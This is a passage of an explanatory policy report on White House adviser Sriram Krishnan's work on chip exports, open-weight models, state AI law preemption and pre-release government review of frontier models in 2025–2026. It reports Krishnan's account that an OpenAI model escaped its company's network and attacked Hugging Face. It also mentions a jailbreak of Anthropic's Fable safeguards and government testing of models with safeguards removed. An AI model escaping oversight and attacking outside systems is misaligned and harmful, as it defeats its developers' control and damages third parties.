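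The administration also took a share of the sales. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and under the H200 arrangement they had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff before they went on to China. Axios had pointed out in September 2025, when an earlier version of this policy applied to the H20, that it is odd to take money from American companies if the aim is for them to outgrow Chinese ones.

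### Location checks and rented chips

The AI Action Plan is stricter about China than Krishnan's speeches were. It recommends exploring location checks on chips. It also calls for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on enforcing export controls and to monitor how buyers use chips in countries with a high risk of diversion.

Location checks could expose a smuggler who ships chips from Malaysia to China, but they would not help if a Chinese company rents the chips over the internet while the chips stay in Malaysia. In November 2026 the department issued a rule requiring any data center outside the United States to get a license if it supplies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing data centers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation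 systems of shopping sites and social networks.

In the same rule, the department requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the rule's timing with Megaspeed, a Chinese company with $12 billion in Nvidia deals. Some of the chips from those deals may have ended up in China. Huang resigned days before the rule came out, after reports of an affair with the Megaspeed associate who had helped arrange the deals.

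The rule also finally abolished Biden's diffusion rule but brought back some of what Krishnan had disliked. Companies in five friendly or neutral countries now face a barrier that companies in most of Europe do not. The new limits are much narrower than Biden's worldwide system and respond to a specific risk. They also resemble the Gulf deals, whose terms included American operators and controls on remote access from the start.

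Krishnan had left by then. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others drafted their regulations, and this may mean that officials elsewhere in the government had lost patience with how the department was handling chip exports.

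### Open-weight models

Countries can get Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips, because many of China's best models are free to download. The AI Action Plan therefore treats open-weight models as a matter of international competition. It says they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it calls for the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

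In May 2025 Krishnan hoped for an American open model that would clearly beat those built under Chinese censorship. According to TBPN Digest, he was rooting for Meta's Llama and a model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI released its model that August.

Fourteen months after that interview, he was less confident. He told Law Disrupted that the United States was "absolutely in the lead" in AI overall but that the lead was small, because open-weight models had come very close to the best closed ones. In September 2025 he had spoken of an "insurmountable lead" if the country built decisively. He now described American open-weight models as "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead". He gave Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a model from the startup Thinking Machines as examples, but he did not mention Llama or OpenAI's model.

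His assessment has held up. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American closed models. CSIS sees an even smaller gap, writing that Chinese open models match the American frontier on key benchmarks and cost less to use. Benchmarks tend to overstate how good slightly weaker models are, because developers can train for them. But a cheap model that is a few months behind is good enough for many customers, and Krishnan wanted to win those customers.

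He said companies choose open-weight models because they can adapt them to their own needs, keep control of them and avoid paying a leading lab's prices. He also thought they had security advantages, and gave an example. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models escaped from the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Krishnan said Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its defense, but they refused because the task looked like hacking. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which did the job well.

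The story supports his point that a company with its own copy of a model does not depend on another company's rules about what it may do. But attackers have the same freedom, and can remove an open model's safeguards and use it without anyone watching. Krishnan did not discuss this risk. His main regret was that the model that helped Hugging Face wasn't American.

The government has done relatively little to change this. The plan mostly recommends indirect help, such as making it easier for startups and universities to get computing power. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for science. In September CAISI published an evaluation that found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. The evaluation may have discouraged some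 buyers, but it did not give them an American alternative.

The grant for open models is small by the industry's standards. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 4,000 times as much. Whether the United States catches up therefore depends mostly on what companies find profitable. Nvidia has a clear reason to give models away, since people who download them need chips to run them, but a company that makes its money selling access to its best model has much less reason to publish it.

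## The effort to override state AI laws

The AI Action Plan proposes fairly mild measures against state AI laws. The White House wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but said the government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws". The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related grants, and that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, check whether such rules get in the way of its work. Less than five months after the plan's release, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Krishnan helped develop that order and defended it in public.

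### Two failures in Congress

Before the plan came out, Congress had rejected preemption, the blocking of state laws by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. The effort failed after a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, hesitated at the last minute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

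The White House released the plan three weeks later, when it had good reason not to restart the fight. Trump was less cautious and called in his launch speech for a single federal standard that would override the states' rules.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed again. Sacks then appealed directly to the president, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. Technology lobbyists worried that by acting alone he had ruined the chances of an effective national law.

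### What Trump ordered in December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, officials are to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

The first method is to sue. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up by memorandum in January 2026. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already override it. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the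 affected farmers were in other states.

Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list had to include any law that makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

States on the list would lose access to the "non-deployment" funds of a $42 billion federal broadband program, the money for things other than building networks. Other agencies were to see whether they could attach conditions to their discretionary grants. A state would have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, promise not to enforce it while it received the money. This was much tougher than the plan, which had only asked agencies to take a state's rules into account.

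The FCC was also to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The theory is that if a state makes a company change an AI model's true answer, it forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

The broadband penalty applies only to states on the Commerce Department's list, and the FCC's deadline starts only when the department publishes it. The list was due on March 11, 2026, and it is not clear that the department ever published one.

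Finally, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to write a proposal for Congress. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. These exceptions cover only the proposal, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, though Sacks promised at the signing not to push back on such laws.

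### Why an order cannot override a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is none of these, so a company that ignored a California AI law because of Trump's order would still be breaking the law.

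Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) made this point the next day about headlines saying that Trump had blocked the states. The order's wording is more careful. For instance, it restricts the broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Each method therefore depends on a court or Congress. A judge has to agree that a state law is invalid, and Congress must have allowed the conditions on a grant. The FCC's assignment looks especially weak, because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, which doesn't obviously cover AI models. The FTC can state how it interprets its statute, but courts don't have to agree.

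In *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) concluded that the order in a way drew even more attention to Congress. Krishnan made a similar point on CNBC the day after the signing. In New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*, he defends the order as necessary but says the issue will eventually require legislation.

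The order doesn't seem to have deterred state legislators. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The sponsor of one Illinois bill told the reporter, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

### Krishnan's part in the order

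In his farewell post, Krishnan listed helping to develop the order among the accomplishments he was proudest of, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026). The American Conservative called him "instrumental in crafting" it, and the Revolving Door Project says he was involved in drafting it. Both published after his post and may have relied on it, so all three accounts could come from Krishnan himself. But the claim is modest, and nobody has contradicted it.

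Krishnan also attended the signing. A photograph published by NTD shows Trump handing him a pen afterward, which presidents often do to thank people who worked on a measure. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), indexes him by name and title. He doesn't seem to have spoken. Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of the transcript, quotes Sacks, Cruz and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but not Krishnan.

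The order gives Sacks's position a role in six places and doesn't mention Krishnan's. So although Krishnan can be credited with helping to develop the order, no particular provision can be traced to him.

New India Abroad reports that Krishnan, defending the order on CNBC, said companies would otherwise face over 1,000 state regulations "already on the books". At the signing, Sacks had said that more than 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures and that over 100 had passed. Either Krishnan or the reporter confused bills with laws, which overstated the number of laws about tenfold.

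Krishnan worked on Congress too. Axios reports that Ryan Baasch, the economic council aide, worked alongside him and Sacks to promote preemption.

### The "four Cs"

The administration released its proposal for Congress in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Revolving Door Project says that Krishnan was also involved in drafting this national framework, though the job formally belonged to Sacks and Kratsios.

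On Law Disrupted, Krishnan summed up the administration's promises as "the four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. He said that until Congress acts, the December order "lays out all the four things that we protect people from". The order names all four in a single sentence, but only as aims for a future law, and it protects nobody in the meantime. It does provide ways to attack state laws, possibly including some that protect the same people.

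The four Cs are a better guide to the framework, which has a part on each of them, along with others on innovation and on training workers. But Krishnan's descriptions don't always match the text:

- On creators, his example was a song by somebody pretending to be Taylor Swift. The framework does ask for protection against unauthorized digital imitations. It leaves to the courts the bigger dispute over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission.
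- On communities, the framework is more specific than Krishnan was and asks Congress to keep households from paying higher electricity bills because of data centers.
- On censorship, he spoke of removing bias from AI models. The framework asks Congress to stop the government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons.

The two versions of the last promise are hard to reconcile. To remove bias from every model, a government has to tell companies what counts as bias, and the framework would forbid that kind of pressure.

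The state laws on the most capable models mainly address catastrophic risk, which is also missing from the four Cs. If Congress overrode those laws and enacted only Krishnan's list, it would remove the states' safety rules without replacing them.

### Fifty sets of rules or one?

Krishnan's main argument is that a startup with a new model should not have to bear the cost of hiring lawyers and a compliance department to work out how to launch it in 50 states. Trump put it more strongly at the signing, saying investment would be impossible if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

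The best-known state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get approval before releasing a model. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Krishnan's point about startups applies better to broad laws like Colorado's, which covered many businesses that used AI for decisions such as hiring.

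He also argued that big states such as New York and California "can really lay down the law" for the whole country, because no company will give up those markets. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the first, because if everyone follows California, companies face one strict set of rules rather than fifty different ones. But it may be the better argument, since people in Ohio or Texas can't vote in California's elections. The California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, which doesn't answer this argument.

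Quinn, the host of Law Disrupted, shares Krishnan's dislike of the patchwork of state AI laws, but he pointed out that Congress has tried for years to pass a national privacy law without success. If Congress also fails to pass an AI law, blocking the states would leave few rules on AI.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) add in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that states can try different approaches and compare results before Congress picks one. That seems to be roughly what has happened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

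A company can often comply with several similar state laws by meeting the strictest, though keeping track of their differences costs money. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines.

### Would SB 1047 have made open-source AI illegal?

Krishnan's main example of dangerous state legislation was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He told Quinn that it "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He said it would have made open-source models "de facto illegal" because chief executives would have had "personal criminal liability" for what happened.

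The bill Newsom vetoed would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to expensive modified versions of them. Meta's largest open model at the time had taken less than 4 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. Developers of the covered models would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and be able to shut it down. The shutdown requirement excluded copies outside the developer's control, such as those other people had downloaded.

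The developer also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably serious harm. The state attorney general could sue for civil penalties. If a violation led to actual harm, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense.

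The part about criminal liability probably comes from an earlier draft, which required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly lied to the state could have been prosecuted, which is very different from being prosecuted for what a stranger did with a model. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, before they passed the bill.

There is a reasonable worry behind the exaggeration. A company cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it, and SB 1047 would have made developers consider the harm that modified versions could do. A cautious company might have kept its largest models closed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists developer liability among the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that later state transparency bills departed from it.

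SB 1047 could have discouraged companies from releasing some very large open models, but it would not have banned open-source AI or imposed criminal liability for what users did. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz when the firm campaigned against the bill, and his account is closer to the warnings of the bill's opponents than to its final text.

### The lawsuits

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over the state's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law Trump had singled out in the December order. Colorado wanted the law to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", AI output that leads to decisions disfavoring protected groups. Trump said the law might force models to give false results.

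The department also objected to Colorado's exemption for AI systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*, the department argued that the exemption allowed businesses to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

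After the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July, but that the administration was still citing it in a new proposal against state AI rules. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, though Colorado politicians had been arguing about the law since they passed it in 2024.

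The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no indication of challenging a state AI law in court or withholding money. The AP seems to have either missed the Colorado case or excluded it because xAI started it.

The second case is hard to reconcile with the four Cs. Minnesota banned "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it was so broad that it violated free speech. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Three weeks earlier Krishnan had told Quinn that the administration wanted to protect people from AI impersonation and keep children safe. A law can serve those goals and still be too broad, but this was an odd one for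 the administration to oppose.

AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the ban on September 4. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not urgent, and the judge thought the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. The ruling did not address whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed. No court is known to have ruled a state AI law invalid in either case.

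### State laws and federal bills in December 2026

Three states now have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster give these terms:

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
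| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Preemption has lost ground in Congress. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the draft spared generally applicable laws and rules for companion chatbots, but could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers.

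Key members of both parties attacked the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier models, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the preemption were narrower.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to set up. On July 28 Krishnan told Quinn he was "very hopeful" that Congress would pass a national framework, though he also called Congress "a very interesting entity".

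Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious frontier AI bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws, which the newsletter called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". California, New York and Illinois could keep their stronger rules if Congress passed any of the three in its current form.

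## Government access to powerful models before release

The AI Action Plan left developers to decide when and how to release their models. In June 2026, eleven months later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Krishnan argued that these actions were compatible with light regulation. According to press reports, he helped arrange testing agreements that May, but there is no record of his part in the June actions.

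### What the plan asked of CAISI

In the plan, the White House asked CAISI to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Officials also had a strategic reason for the testing, because American models were the most capable and any dangers that testers found in them would probably appear in foreign models before long.

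The plan, whose text AGORA reproduces, recommends four actions on the subject. CAISI should test American models together with their developers and other expert agencies, and examine adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other malicious behavior. The plan also recommends hiring leading AI researchers and keeping the tests up to date.

The plan did not say what should happen if a model did badly, so officials had to work that out themselves the following spring.

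According to MeriTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements dating from August 2024, when Biden was president and CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated their terms to fit its own priorities.

### How Mythos changed the debate

Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. This skill can help defenders repair the flaws as well as help attackers break in.

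Krishnan said on Law Disrupted that the administration learned of Anthropic's Mythos model a week or two before the company announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. The program let selected organizations use Mythos to secure their own software. Krishnan said Anthropic had come to the government on its own initiative, though he wasn't sure whom it had approached first.

He said officials saw an opportunity to make American software much safer, but also worried about a foreign government or a "17-year-old script kiddie" (a novice who hacks with other people's tools) getting the same abilities. He recalled Vice President Vance saying that Microsoft and Apple could look after themselves and asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana.

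The government was on bad terms with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to banks helped reopen communication.

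Mythos may not have been far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an early version of Mythos completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. Ten tries are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that restricting Mythos alone would not have given defenders much extra time.

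By early May the administration was considering government review of powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called this a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. A month earlier, officials had reportedly pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. Ball, the plan's main drafter, discussed the change of mood in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), a podcast episode about a possible "FDA for AI" at the White House.

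The government took four steps between early May and late June:

| Step | What companies had to do | For how long | Could they refuse? | Krishnan's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Let CAISI test models before and after release | No published limit | Yes | Reportedly one of a team that helped |
| June 2 executive order | Offer models with advanced hacking abilities to the government early | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Yes | None documented |
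| June 12 export controls on Anthropic | Cut off all foreign nationals from two models | Apparently less than seven weeks for one of them | No | None documented |
| Late June request to OpenAI | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | About two weeks | Formally, yes | None documented |

### The May agreements

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced the agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

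The announcement describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and does not mention any power to stop a release. A company would apparently break no rule by releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

The Next Web reported that Krishnan "helped broker" the deals. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, which relays a Bloomberg report, makes the weaker claim that he was "part of a team" that helped the three companies agree. The weaker claim is safer and is compatible with NIST's announcement, which credits Commerce Secretary Lutnick's direction, quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, and does not mention Krishnan. He knew the industry well and could have been useful in such talks, but neither report specifies what he did.

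The Next Web also reports that the agreements include a 30-day review window. NIST's announcement includes no such window, and the reporter probably confused the agreements with the executive order Trump had signed a few days before the article appeared.

### The voluntary order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", reportedly after several technology executives objected. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration before he signed a narrower version on June 2.

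Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It would work roughly like this:

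1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure before others get it.

The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release.

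Trump added that nothing in this section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limited what officials could do under the section but did not affect their other legal powers, including export controls.

The order also moved much of the responsibility away from CAISI, which it doesn't name. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA were to lead the work, and the Commerce Department would be consulted through NIST. The order's test covers only hacking, whereas the plan had called for tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

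Most of the rest of the order concerns cyber defense. Trump told officials to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools. These measures address a worry similar to the one Krishnan attributed to Vance.

Krishnan announced his departure four days after the signing. The order required officials to consult Kratsios, the president's science adviser, so Kratsios's staff could have commented on drafts. No public account credits Krishnan with any of that work.

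### The controls on Anthropic

On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Anthropic received a mandatory directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos for the general public with extra safeguards. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

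Anthropic shut both models down for everybody, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models could find them too, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

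Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have known more than they told the company. Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. The Transformer piece was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings, but doubted that export controls could contain the danger. In the week of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released models that the piece considered comparable and that anyone could download.

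Krishnan, citing Sacks, explained on Law Disrupted that the government had felt "caught by surprise". It isn't clear whether he meant Mythos's first appearance in April or the jailbreak in June. If he meant the launch of Fable, the explanation is weak, because Anthropic says it spent the preceding weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. The officials who took part in the tests may not have been the ones who were surprised.

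Anthropic could not lawfully refuse, since breaking export controls can lead to large fines and prison. The company's statement gives no end date for the directive. But by July 28, Krishnan was describing Fable as a model "which I think all of us can use", and Quinn, his host, called the block temporary. Krishnan still worked at the White House when Lutnick signed the letter, but nobody has reported that he was involved in it.

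### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, based on one source, that the government wanted OpenAI to offer its next model only to a small group of approved partners at first. The article described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed to start with 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company said this was not how it preferred to release models.

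Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its model Sol found the beginnings of ways to attack the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working attack. That put it below the threshold for critical cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI described the limited launch as a transitional measure while the framework from the June 2 order did not yet exist.

On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model series two days later (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). A White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", arguing that OpenAI didn't need permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

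That was legally true. But OpenAI received this request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, where Trump had originally placed Krishnan. Krishnan was in his last week at the White House, and the reports do not connect him with the request.

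### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

Krishnan made his best-known statement on the subject to the *Financial Times* on July 3, just after leaving. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* quotes him as saying, "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs for sale only if companies show that they are safe and effective. Krishnan objected to any central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", and said this was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

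He told Law Disrupted that officials could oppose such an agency and still want to see a few models early. Early access would apply only to models with exceptional hacking abilities, or a few other abilities he did not name. If a model is brilliant at something else, he said, "the government doesn't care." Companies would give officials a "heads up", and defenders would fix their systems before attackers could use the model.

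This argument works well for software flaws, because once a bank has repaired a flaw, it matters much less that an attacker's AI model can find it. But the head start has to be long enough. Krishnan spoke of "maybe a few days", and a rural hospital can take months to install an update. The argument works less well for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

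He was less careful with his examples of bad regulation. He was right that nuclear approvals have been slow and rare, but wrong to say that regulators had not approved a single reactor for more than thirty years before this administration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two in Georgia in 2012, and both are now running.

Critics thought the government was already licensing models without published rules. Axios wrote that Lutnick's controls were "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could spread to other AI companies. The *Financial Times* also reported Krishnan's promise alongside the two interventions of the previous month.

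Much of this disagreement is about what counts as licensing. If it means an agency with application forms and months of review, Krishnan was right that there was no licensing. The GPT-5.6 limits lasted about two weeks, while the FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within about ten months of accepting the application. But if licensing means needing the government's permission, both companies were subject to it, since Anthropic needed permission to restore foreigners' access to its models and OpenAI needed it for each early customer.

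A formal license also has some advantages for the applicant. The FDA publishes its standards, works to deadlines and must give reasons when it rejects a drug. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening with no specific details. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, which had suffered more from government intervention than any other company, was therefore asking for more formal regulation than Krishnan would accept.

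Quinn asked Krishnan directly whether the government could block a release. Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot," saying that the AI companies and the government had the same goals and worked well together. This was his weakest answer, because the government had forced two models off the market about six weeks earlier despite the developer's public objections.

In the administration's defense, officials were dealing with a new kind of model before they had any procedure for it. A clear framework would have answered much of the criticism.

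### A framework that the public cannot read

Officials said they finished the framework on time, at the start of August. They had shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and taken their comments, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 several large technology companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it.

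Fortune (2026) reported two days after the meeting that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. Its text was secret, so the public did not learn which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. The secrecy also left unresolved whether the review was really voluntary, which *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had called unclear in late July.

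There is good reason to keep the hacking test itself secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a published test and attackers might learn from it what to look for. But the White House could disclose the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy is also harder on some companies than others. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small lab can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't plan around a threshold it has never seen. Limiting early access to trusted partners is especially awkward for the open-weight models that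 Krishnan wanted more American companies to publish.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still unpublished on September 10. It doesn't seem to have been published since. The largest developers have agreed to the formal review program, but outsiders can't tell how it treats a company that declines to take part.

### An industry body instead of a regulator

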